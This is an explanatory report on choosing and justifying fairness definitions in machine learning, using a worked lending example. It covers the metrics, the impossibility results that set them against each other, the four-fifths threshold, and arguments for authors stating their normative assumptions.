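# Choosing and Justifying a Fairness Definition in Machine Learning Studies

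## What a fairness definition is and how a study uses one

Lenders, employers and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or release before trial. Such a model learns from past cases to predict an outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and someone then acts on the prediction. Researchers in machine learning fairness study whether these predictions disadvantage people because of their sex, race or another characteristic. To test this with data, they need a fairness definition, which is a mathematical condition that a model must meet to count as fair. For example, one definition could require equal approval rates for men and women, and another could require equal error rates.

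In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) counted more than twenty fairness definitions from the preceding few years and tried sixteen on one task. They trained a standard classifier to predict good or bad credit for German loan applicants, then compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women. They judged that it met six definitions, failed eight and partly met two, though for one of the six they first retrained it without any information on gender. A researcher could therefore have called the classifier fair or unfair and cited a published definition in support.

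### The confusion matrix and its rates

Suppose a lender uses a binary classifier, a model with two possible outputs: 1 if it predicts an applicant will repay and 0 if it predicts they will default. The lender approves everyone with a 1. The sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, splits the applicants into groups A and B. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay. Counting applicants by predicted and true outcome gives four numbers, which make up the confusion matrix.

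| Group A | Would repay | Would default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicts repayment | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false positives (FP) |
| Model predicts default | 100 false negatives (FN) | 400 true negatives (TN) |

Nearly every group comparison in the field starts from these four cells. The rates differ mainly in their denominators:

- Base rate, the share of the group that would truly repay: (TP + FN) / everyone = 0.50. This is a fact about the applicants, whatever the model predicts.
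- Selection rate, the share that gets the positive prediction: (TP + FP) / everyone = 0.50.
- True positive rate, the share approved among those who would repay: TP / (TP + FN) = 0.80.
- False positive rate, the share approved among those who would default: FP / (FP + TN) = 0.20.
- Positive predictive value, the share who would repay among those approved: TP / (TP + FP) = 0.80.

"Positive" only means "coded as 1". In *Fairness Metrics*, Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) give the example of a positive outcome in which a parolee commits a new crime. A false positive in lending is a loan to someone who defaults, while in a bail decision it can mean jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

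### The main definitions

In this report, D is the prediction, Y is the true outcome and G is the group. Most classifiers first produce a score S, usually an estimate of the probability that Y = 1, and predict 1 when the score passes a cut-off. Much of the rest of the report concerns five definitions.

- Demographic parity means equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). True outcomes play no part in it.
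- Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Of the people who would repay, the same share in each group gets a loan.
- Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity means equal positive predictive values: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). An approval is equally likely to be correct in either group.
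- Calibration concerns the score: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and each group g. Of the applicants in a group who score 0.7, 70% repay.

Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity because predictive parity pools everyone above the cut-off, and the mix of scores in that pool may differ between groups. If most approved applicants in A score around 0.9 and most in B score around 0.6, a much larger share of approvals will turn out to be correct in A than in B, even though the score is calibrated in both groups.

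All five compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires similar predictions for similar people, given an agreed measure of similarity. Causal definitions start from a diagram of how personal attributes influence one another. They rule out any effect of the sensitive attribute that reaches the prediction through a path the analyst considers illegitimate.

### One condition, several names

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" and compiled a catalogue of definitions in a single notation. *A Clarification of the Nuances in the Fairness Metrics Landscape*, a 2021 survey, describes a "zoo of definitions". Much of the confusion comes from harmless duplication, which a table can sort out.

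| Definition | Other names in the literature |
| --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | statistical parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rate |
| Equal opportunity | false negative error rate balance |
| Equalized odds | error rate balance, separation, conditional procedure accuracy equality |
| Predictive parity | outcome test |
| Calibration | test-fairness, matching conditional frequencies, well-calibration, calibration within groups |

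Cases where one name covers different conditions are harder. Verma and Rubin list "disparate mistreatment" as a synonym for equalized odds, while Mitchell and colleagues report that the term covers equal accuracy and all the error-based conditions, including predictive parity. Garg and colleagues note that some authors also use "predictive parity" for a stricter condition, under which rejections must also be equally reliable in each group. Chouldechova uses "calibration" in a weaker sense, which requires a given score to correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups but does not require a score of 0.7 to correspond to a 70% rate. Two papers can therefore report passing the same named definition after checking different conditions, an ambiguity that stating the formula removes.

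### Three models, three winners

The lender's second group, group B, also has 1,000 applicants, but only 300 of them would repay, a base rate of 30%. The lender is choosing among three models that give identical results in group A. In group B, Model 1 produces 240 true positives and 140 false positives, Model 2 produces 270 and 230, and Model 3 produces 200 and 50.

| | Group A, all models | Group B, Model 1 | Group B, Model 2 | Group B, Model 3 |
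| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

A fairness metric is a number that measures how far a model departs from a fairness definition. The simplest metric is the gap between the two groups' rates, which is zero when the model fully satisfies the definition.

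| Definition | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity (gap in selection rate) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equal opportunity (gap in true positive rate) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Equalized odds (larger of the gaps in true and false positive rate) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Predictive parity (gap in positive predictive value) | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0 |

Model 1 is the fairest by equalized odds, Model 2 by demographic parity and Model 3 by predictive parity, each with a perfect score of zero. A fourth model that makes mistakes could not score zero on all three, because the definitions conflict mathematically when base rates are unequal.

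The table has no row for calibration because four counts per group are not enough to check it. All three models could use the same perfectly calibrated score. Model 1 approves 130 more people in group B than Model 3 does, of whom 40 repay, and Model 2 approves another 120, of whom 30 repay. One would expect this pattern if a lender kept the same score and lowered the cut-off for group B twice.

### From a definition to a reported number

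To calculate a number from the chosen definition, the author still has to decide which groups to compare, where to put the cut-off, whether to use the decisions or the scores behind them, how to express the gap, and what to do when there are more than two groups.

The data often limit the choice of groups. Verma and Rubin's dataset records sex and marital status in a single field and contains no single women, so they also excluded single men from the comparison. Of the categories whose weights they list, their classifier favoured single men most, so comparing all men with all women might have given a different result.

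The cut-off can be just as contentious. Several of the best-known arguments in the field concern COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica set the cut-off for "high risk" at 4, but critics thought 7 was more suitable. Chouldechova repeated the analysis across the whole range of cut-offs and found that Black and white defendants had unequal error rates at both 4 and 7, so that finding did not depend on which of the two was used. Predictive parity, however, held only at cut-offs of 4 or higher.

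An author can also compare average scores instead of applying a cut-off. On the German credit data, Verma and Rubin found that 70% of the men with bad credit were predicted to have good credit, against 55% of the women, a gap of 0.15. The average scores of the same people were 0.61 and 0.52, a gap of 0.09. Both gaps measure the difference in how leniently the same classifier rated men and women with bad credit, but a reader who saw them in separate papers would probably think the classifier with the 0.09 gap was fairer.

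A study then compares the groups' rates as a difference or a ratio. Model 1 selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, which gives a difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.76 (0.38 / 0.50). The same difference between rates of 0.92 and 0.80 would give a ratio of 0.87, and between rates of 0.14 and 0.02 a ratio of 0.14. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for the ratio because a difference ignores how common the event is, so it understates disparities when rates are low, and a threshold set for one task does not carry over to another. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a mitigation method, a procedure meant to make a model fairer, cuts the error rates of two groups from 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.09 and 0.03. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, but the ratio of the higher rate to the lower grows from 2 to 3, so a paper using the difference would report that the method works,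 while one using the ratio would report that it does harm.

Ratios become erratic when the smaller rate is close to zero. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) raises this problem for face verification, where a good system very rarely matches two different people by mistake. Ratios also depend on which outcome the author codes as positive. Model 1 rejects 50% of group A and 62% of group B, a ratio of 0.81, but its acceptance rates of 50% and 38% give a ratio of 0.76. The difference is 0.12 in both cases. Readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference from the rates, so neither measure replaces reporting the rates.

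An absolute gap also doesn't show which group is favoured. Model 2's gap in true positive rates favours group B and Model 3's favours group A, but the gap table does not show this. The direction is easy to get wrong. In their loan example, Garg and colleagues give false positive rates of 0.2 for one group and 0.4 for the other, while the counts in their table imply the reverse. The gap is 0.2 either way and their verdict stands, but readers need the counts to see which group has the higher rate.

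With three or more groups, a study needs a way to combine the groups' rates into one number. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) subtracts the smallest rate from the largest, and allows for groups that combine attributes, such as Black women and white men. This is simple, but adding a group can never reduce the difference, so a study with eight groups will tend to report a worse figure than a study with two. The face verification study computes several summaries. One divides the worst group's error rate by the best group's. Another divides it by the geometric mean of all the groups' error rates, which is steadier when a single group has almost no errors. A third is the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly errors are distributed across groups.

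### The four-fifths convention

Measuring the gap does not settle whether a model meets the definition. Real models almost never have a gap of exactly zero, so the author has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Verma and Rubin judged this by eye, without stating a tolerance. They called the difference between 0.68 and 0.71 minor and passed it, but failed the difference between 0.81 and 0.75.

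The best-known fixed tolerance comes from US employment guidance. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Four agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, adopted the guidelines in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Machine learning researchers adopted the ratio and its 0.8 threshold, often under the name "disparate impact", and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the measure as a general convention across fairness research. By this standard, Model 1 shows adverse impact with a ratio of 0.76, despite its perfect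 score on equalized odds. The German credit classifier, which its authors judged to fail demographic parity, would pass with a ratio of 0.93.

The original four-fifths rule has qualifications that much research has dropped. A difference within the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. For example, if each group has ten applicants, and five are selected from one and three from the other, the ratio of selection rates is 0.6, but selecting one more person from the second group raises it to 0.8. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes standard practice as choosing one metric, computing one number and comparing it with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. He objects that this raises false alarms in small groups and misses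 real disparities in large ones.

The legal basis for the 0.8 threshold has also weakened. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its hiring regulations. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its own version, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Title VII, which makes employers liable for unjustified disparate impact, is unchanged, according to the same article. Researchers can still use 0.8 as a common benchmark, but US guidance is now a poor reason for choosing it.

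### Naming, justifying and checking

An author can name a fairness definition, give a reason for choosing it, and show whether the study's conclusion holds under a different one. An author can do any of these without the others.

Naming a fairness definition properly, rather than just saying "Model 1 is fair", means stating the choices that go with it, such as the groups compared and the cut-off used. A claim such as "Model 1 has equal true and false positive rates in groups A and B at the lender's current cut-off" is specific enough to check and repeat, though it doesn't explain why those rates in particular matter.

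A reason for choosing a fairness definition ties it to the decision at hand. For example, a lender's main worry may be turning down creditworthy people. The Uniform Guidelines contain a small precedent for asking for such a reason. Under their documentation section, an employer who determines adverse impact by a method other than the four-fifths rule should have a justification for that method available (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

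Researchers can test whether a conclusion depends on the chosen fairness definition by repeating the comparison under other definitions. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) does this for face recognition, varying the metric, the grouping and the cut-off, and computes an index of how often the verdicts conflict. One of its datasets has no demographic labels, so the groups there are stand-ins, and the results are better evidence of how metrics behave than of bias against particular people. Repeating a comparison this way needs no moral argument and can reduce the need for one. If one model beats another under every plausible definition, the choice of definition hardly affects that conclusion. For any two of the lender's three models, though, at least one definition favours each, so a claim that one is fairer rests entirely on the reason for choosing the definition behind it.

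## Why the definitions cannot all be satisfied

Half of group A would repay a loan but only 30% of group B would. That difference alone prevents any model from meeting demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once, however much data or training the lender uses. The problem is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold together.

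### Predictive parity against equalized odds

Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for its positive predictive value. In a group of N people, pN would repay and (1 − p)N would default, so

TP = p × N × TPR and FP = (1 − p) × N × FPR.

Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the ratio of wrong approvals to right ones is

FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Putting the first line into the second and solving for the false positive rate gives

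FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova used this identity to explain why COMPAS could not have equal error rates. It holds for any confusion matrix with at least one true positive, regardless of how the model works. For Model 1 in group A, it gives 0.50/0.50 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.80 = 0.20. In group B, where 140 approvals are wrong and 240 are right, it gives 0.30/0.70 × 140/240 × 0.80 = 0.20. Both results match the rates in the earlier table.

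If the two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the only factor in the identity that still differs is p/(1 − p). It is 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B, so group A's false positive rate must be 7/3 times group B's. PPV, TPR and FPR therefore cannot all be equal across the groups unless the model has no false positives or no true positives. A model with no false positives can equalize all three without being perfect. For example, a lender that approved only applicants who were certain to repay, and approved the same small share of creditworthy people in each group, would meet both definitions while turning most creditworthy people away.

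In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the two groups' error rates had to differ at any cut-off where COMPAS had equal PPV. She calculated that, with PPV held at the white defendants' 0.591, equal false positive rates would have required COMPAS to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend (a false negative rate of about 0.7).

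### Demographic parity against equalized odds

A group's approvals come from its repayers and its defaulters, so

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

gap in selection rate = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rate,

as Garg and colleagues show. For Model 1 this is (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.12, the gap reported earlier. It closes only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the model approves defaulters as readily as repayers and the lender might as well draw lots. The better a model with equalized odds separates the two, the further it moves from demographic parity.

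Both conflicts arise because, once a group's size and base rate are known, its confusion matrix has only two free numbers, TP and FP. Any two of the four rates therefore normally determine the other two. The table below shows what group B would need for each pair of rates to match group A's, with group A held at its current rates (selection 0.50, TPR 0.80, FPR 0.20, PPV 0.80).

| Rates that match | Selection rate in B | TPR in B | FPR in B | PPV in B |
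| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPR and FPR | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| TPR and PPV | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| TPR and selection rate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| FPR and selection rate | impossible: needs 360 repayers, B has 300 | | | |
| PPV and selection rate | impossible: needs 400 repayers | | | |
| FPR and PPV | impossible: needs 560 repayers | | | |

The impossible pairs become possible if the lender also changes its decisions in group A. It could satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity by approving 30% of each group, with 80% of approvals correct. But it would then approve 240 of the 500 creditworthy people in group A (48%) and 240 of the 300 in group B (80%). According to Garg and colleagues, this pair generally requires true positive rates to be inversely proportional to base rates. When base rates are far apart, the lender must therefore reject a large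 share of the creditworthy people in the group with the higher base rate.

### The same conflict for risk scores

The lender might hope to avoid all this by giving each applicant a score and leaving the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores run into the same difficulty. They considered three conditions:

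- Calibration within groups, in the strict sense defined earlier.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

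The proof is short. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so the lender needs

0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 and 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and the lender could satisfy them by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that score would be useless for choosing between applicants. The result applies to human judgement as well as algorithms, and it still holds when each group has its own scoring rule.

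Calibration also conflicts with equal average scores, since a calibrated score must average 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. But a calibrated score can still produce equal selection rates at a particular cut-off. Garg and colleagues construct such a score for two groups with base rates of 56% and 51%. A cut-off of 0.49 selects 60% of each group, but a cut-off of 0.55 selects 40% of one and 20% of the other. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes a related 2021 result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who give the conditions under which scores can be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. Whether two definitions conflict can therefore depend on whether the author applies them to the scores or to the decisions.

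### Reading a claim of fairness

When base rates differ, an imperfect model that meets one well-known definition of fairness almost certainly fails another, so readers need to know which definition a paper is using when it calls a model fair. Likewise, a mitigation method that turned the lender's Model 3 into Model 1 would close the gap in equalized odds but open one in predictive parity, so whether it appears to succeed depends on which gap the author reports. Failing a definition does not necessarily indicate careless modelling, since the failure may follow mathematically from meeting another definition.

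Adding more definitions does not settle whether a model is fair either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another. I would give this result limited weight, because the other criterion can be any measurable difference between the groups, including one nobody would object to.

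The theorems do not show which definition is right. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation on how to resolve the conflicts. Penn and Patty compare choosing a definition to asking a statistician whether a false positive is worse than a false negative, a question that has no answer until someone specifies who bears the consequences. The proofs also take the recorded outcomes as given. Chouldechova points out that her data include only the reoffending that the authorities detected, so if they catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other, the measured base rates and error rates are misleading.

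### How much conflict a small tolerance removes

The exact theorems also give little information about the size of the conflict, and a lender may not mind a gap of a few percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, under which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This requirement is loose. With a 5% tolerance, their formula rules nothing out unless base rates differ by more than about 32 percentage points.

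Matsui Smola and Smola's bounds are tighter. For a perfectly calibrated score and the lender's 20-point gap in base rates, keeping each balance condition to within 5 points forces the score to be within 0.25 of the true outcome on average. A calibrated score that rated everyone at either 14% or 86% would be accurate enough. For demographic parity and equalized odds, their bound is

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rate + larger gap in TPR or FPR) / gap in base rate.

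If the lender allows each gap on the right to be as large as 5 points, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, below Model 1's 0.60. If the base rates differed by only 10 points, the limit would be 1, which no model can exceed.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) make the most optimistic case in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They looked for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that were close to equal across groups. Counting in whole percentage points, they found 3,640 feasible combinations when the rates had to match exactly and 199,314 when the rates could differ by up to 10 points. All of the exact matches had equal base rates. They concluded that a 5-point tolerance is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20.

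They then used five real datasets covering exams, loans, diabetes, employment and similar outcomes. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute, an optimisation program searched for a set of people to select that met all three constraints without lowering PPV. The program varied the number of people selected, and 30% of the selections in each set had to be errors. It found a suitable set for at least one size in 29 of the 32 cases.

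| Outcome and groups | Largest gap in base rate | Share of people selected for which a suitable set exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 12 points | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time in New York, four racial groups | 21 points | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 45 points | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 18 points | none |
| Ukrainian exam, girls and boys | 6 points | none |

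The last two rows show that compatibility depends on more than the size of the gap in base rates. The definitions are easiest to satisfy together when base rates are near 50%, but only 11% of students had the outcome in the German exam and 7% in the Ukrainian one. Selecting fewer people makes the definitions easier to reconcile, because a well-calibrated model is more often right about its highest-scoring cases. Splitting the groups further, for example by race and sex together, usually makes them harder to reconcile, because the largest gap in base rates tends to grow.

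This is good evidence that suitable selections exist, but weaker evidence that anyone can train a model to make them. The program used each person's true outcome to choose the set, whereas a real model has to predict that outcome. Bell and colleagues leave open the problem of finding such a model.

In the lender example, if group A keeps its TPR of 0.80, FPR of 0.20 and PPV of 0.80, a 5-point tolerance allows group B a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.15. Group B's PPV would then be 0.71, which is 9 points below group A's and so outside the tolerance. A 7-point tolerance is just enough, with a TPR of 0.87, an FPR of 0.13 and a PPV of 0.74 for group B. But the model would have to separate repayers from defaulters considerably better in group B than in group A, and the lender may not have the data to do this.

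Some methods aim directly for approximate compatibility. Bell and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Hsu and colleagues that optimises for demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a narrower guarantee for a method that turns calibrated scores into decisions with predictive parity. If the scores are off by at most 3 points, for instance, the gap between groups is at most 6 points, both in PPV and in the share of rejected people who had the outcome.

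### Changing the base rates

All these results treat base rates as fixed, but people sometimes change their behaviour in response to how an institution will classify them. Penn and Patty model a case in which people decide whether to comply with a rule. Their scheme first randomises some decisions so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates. It then adjusts the reward or penalty attached to each decision until both groups comply at the same rate. The groups then have equal base rates, so predictive parity also holds and the definitions no longer conflict.

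Under this scheme, however, the same decision may carry a larger fine or a smaller benefit for one group than for the other. Penn and Patty show that both definitions can be satisfied with equal stakes in some cases, but not in general. The scheme is theoretical, and it could not work for an outcome that people cannot control, such as an inherited disease. Where it does apply, reporting only equal error rates and equal PPV would not reveal the unequal treatment, so a study would also need to report the fine or benefit that each decision carries for each group.

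## The case for requiring a stated justification

When base rates differ between groups, an author has to choose among conflicting definitions of fairness. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, write that this choice needs "a moral, not a technical, justification". Several arguments support requiring authors to state that justification in writing.

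### Two assumptions about the data

The lender's records show that 50% of group A and 30% of group B repay. One analyst may take this gap as a real difference in ability to repay. Another may suspect that the records exaggerate the gap, perhaps because loan officers gave group A more time before recording a default. The two analysts would probably choose different fairness definitions.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, turned this disagreement into mathematics. They distinguish the qualities on which a decision-maker would ideally base a decision, such as an applicant's true reliability, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as a credit history. Nobody can observe the true qualities directly, so any guarantee of fairness depends on an assumption about them. They describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews:

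- "What you see is what you get": two people's measurements differ by about as much as the people themselves do. A model that gives similar outputs to people with similar records then also gives similar outputs to people who really are similar. This supports individual fairness.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities, or the decision-maker should treat them as if they did. A gap in the records then reflects distorted measurement or circumstances outside people's control. This supports demographic parity.

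Friedler and colleagues prove a guarantee for each pairing and show that swapping them causes problems. For instance, if the groups really differ, equalizing their approval rates gives the better-qualified group worse decisions than its members' abilities warrant.

The argument for disclosure then runs as follows:

1. A fairness definition delivers what it promises only under some assumption about how the data relate to people's true qualities.
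2. The data cannot confirm that assumption, because nobody can observe the true qualities.
3. A reader who rejects the assumption has no reason to accept the claim of fairness.
4. An author who claims that a model is fair should therefore state the assumption.

The argument is sound, but outside evidence can help more than it implies, and authors can often use such evidence to support their assumption as well as state it. Friedler and colleagues themselves cite research indicating that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. A lender could similarly check whether its officers applied deadlines evenly.

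The two worldviews are an incomplete guide to choosing a fairness definition. They offer little help with equal opportunity, predictive parity or calibration. Neither guarantee applies if the groups really differ but the records exaggerate the difference. Even if the records are accurate, the guarantee of individual fairness holds for scores but not for yes-or-no decisions, since any cut-off separates some applicants who are almost identical.

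### Stating values as openly as mathematics

Machine learning researchers already state their mathematical assumptions. For example, a proof that a training method works may assume that the method is minimizing a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and readers know not to rely on the proof for other functions. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, argues that normative assumptions, which concern what is right or valuable, limit the use of a result in the same way. If this is why researchers should state their mathematical assumptions, they should state their normative ones too.

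In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) examine what happens when authors leave such assumptions unstated. The studies they criticize treat fairness and accuracy as competing goals, so that improving one reduces the other. The most serious contradiction is that researchers often want fairer models because past discrimination has corrupted the recorded outcomes, but then measure accuracy against those same outcomes.

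For example, suppose 200 of the lender's 700 recorded defaulters in group B would have repaid on the terms that group A received, and that Model 1 approves 20% of them, as it does of recorded defaulters generally. Its true positive rate in group B is then 0.56 (280 / 500) instead of 0.80, so the two groups' rates differ by 0.24 even though the model satisfies equal opportunity perfectly on the recorded data. Now suppose a new model approves all 200 and changes nothing else. Accuracy in group B falls from 80% to 64% on the recorded data, but rises from 68% to 84% once those 200 applicants are correctly labeled as people who would have repaid. A study that used only the records would report this improvement as a loss of accuracy caused by making the model fairer.

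Cooper and Abrams describe three other problems:

- Most of these studies define fairness as equal rates. This leaves no room for policies such as affirmative action, which deliberately treat groups differently to correct a past disadvantage.
- Some studies are meant to inform policy, which has long-term effects, but count only immediate costs and benefits. A 2017 study of bail by Corbett-Davies and colleagues ignores the possibility that detaining people makes them more likely to be arrested later.
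- Some authors propose collecting more data on disadvantaged groups to make predictions about them more accurate. This adds to the surveillance of people whom the authorities already watch more closely. One study did include a cost for collecting each piece of information, but assumed that the cost was the same for everyone, although disclosing gender identity can cost a transgender person far more.

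These examples show that the contradictions exist, but not how common they are. Cooper calls the 2020 paper preliminary and builds each of its two main criticisms around a single study. Some of the assumptions were also stated openly, such as the bail researchers' assumption that policymakers would prefer the rule that "maximizes immediate utility". Critics could identify and challenge that assumption because it was in the paper, which is a good reason for disclosure. But disclosure did not make the assumption any better. Cooper and Abrams accept that stating assumptions is not enough, and they also recommend varying them. For example, researchers who propose collecting more data could set a limit on surveillance and see how much of the improvement in fairness remains.

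### Evidence that a metric measures fairness

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) approaches the problem from the social sciences, where researchers routinely study things they cannot observe. For example, researchers infer a person's socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation. Such measurements can be badly wrong. The paper cites a Human Rights Watch report on a UK benefits system that calculated monthly income over a rolling period. The system could count two monthly salaries of £1,000 as £2,000 earned in one month, and cut the claimant's benefit.

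When social scientists measure something unobservable, they expect evidence of validity, meaning evidence that the measure captures what the researcher intends. Fairness is also unobservable, and a gap in true positive rates is only one way to measure it. An author who reports such a gap as a measure of fairness should therefore argue for its validity.

People also disagree about what fairness is. Suppose two analysts believe that creditworthy applicants in each group should have the same chance of a loan. One compares approval rates among repayers, and the other compares repayers' average scores. They disagree only about measurement, and they can settle the matter by looking at how the lender uses the scores. A third analyst, who believes that both groups should have equal access to credit regardless of their repayment rates, disagrees with them about values. Jacobs and Wallach argue that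 many disputes over fairness definitions are about values, and that conducting them in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

Two fairness metrics can disagree without either being faulty, because the definitions behind them conflict. This limits the comparison with social science, where a new measure of socioeconomic status should broadly agree with established ones. Authors can reasonably be expected to state what they mean by fairness, explain why the metric fits that meaning, and give evidence that the recorded outcomes are suitable. The last is the easiest to check. The documentation for COMPAS, for instance, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, which may not match actual reoffending.

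### When demographic parity is defensible

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, show how much work a good justification can take. They begin by splitting "we're all equal" into the claim that the groups have equal abilities today and the claim that they had equal potential at birth, though schooling, family wealth or discrimination may since have made their abilities differ. Some of these influences are unjust, and which ones people consider unjust depends partly on their theories of justice.

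This suggests enforcing demographic parity if and only if the groups had equal potential and the differences between them come from either unjust circumstances or faulty measurements. Hertweck and colleagues test this rule with two hypothetical cases.

In one example, discrimination forces many mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop a severe congenital disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfectly accurate test identifies who needs it. The disadvantaged group receives the treatment more often, which violates demographic parity, the rule that treatment rates must be equal. Equalizing the rates would benefit nobody, because it would mean either leaving a child with the disorder or treating one who did not need it.

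In the other case, rescue drones search for people after a flood. The drones save more lives per flight in the crowded city, where most of one group lives, so members of that group might be ten times as likely to be rescued. No injustice determined where people live, and the difference isn't due to faulty measurement. Equal chances of rescue still seem a legitimate aim, even if they have to be balanced against the number of lives saved. Hertweck and colleagues admit that this example is weaker, and someone who cares only about the total would reject it.

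The medical case alone shows that citing historical injustice is not enough to justify demographic parity. The author also has to consider how equal rates would affect people. Hertweck and Heitz suggest that demographic parity may make sense if unjust circumstances caused the differences and if enforcing it at least does not harm the disadvantaged group. Readers can check or dispute both conditions in a particular case.

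### Who benefits and who has a claim

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, offer a more general procedure, based on a principle by Loi, Herlitz and Heidari called fair equality of chances. The author identifies the benefit U that the decisions distribute, the groups G, and the justifier J, which is whatever entitles some people to more of the benefit than others. Fairness then requires people with the same J to expect the same benefit in each group:

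E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B), for every morally relevant value j.

Different answers lead to different definitions.

| Benefit | Who has an equal claim to it | Resulting definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The positive decision | Everyone | Demographic parity |
| The positive decision | People with the same true outcome | Equalized odds |
| The positive decision | People with a positive true outcome; others do not matter for fairness | Equal opportunity |
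| The positive outcome | People who received a positive decision | Predictive parity |

As an example of the last row, Hertweck and Heitz describe a car rental company that warns some customers that a Ferrari would be dangerous for them. The customers' safety depends on the outcome, and those who receive the same advice may fairly expect the same risk.

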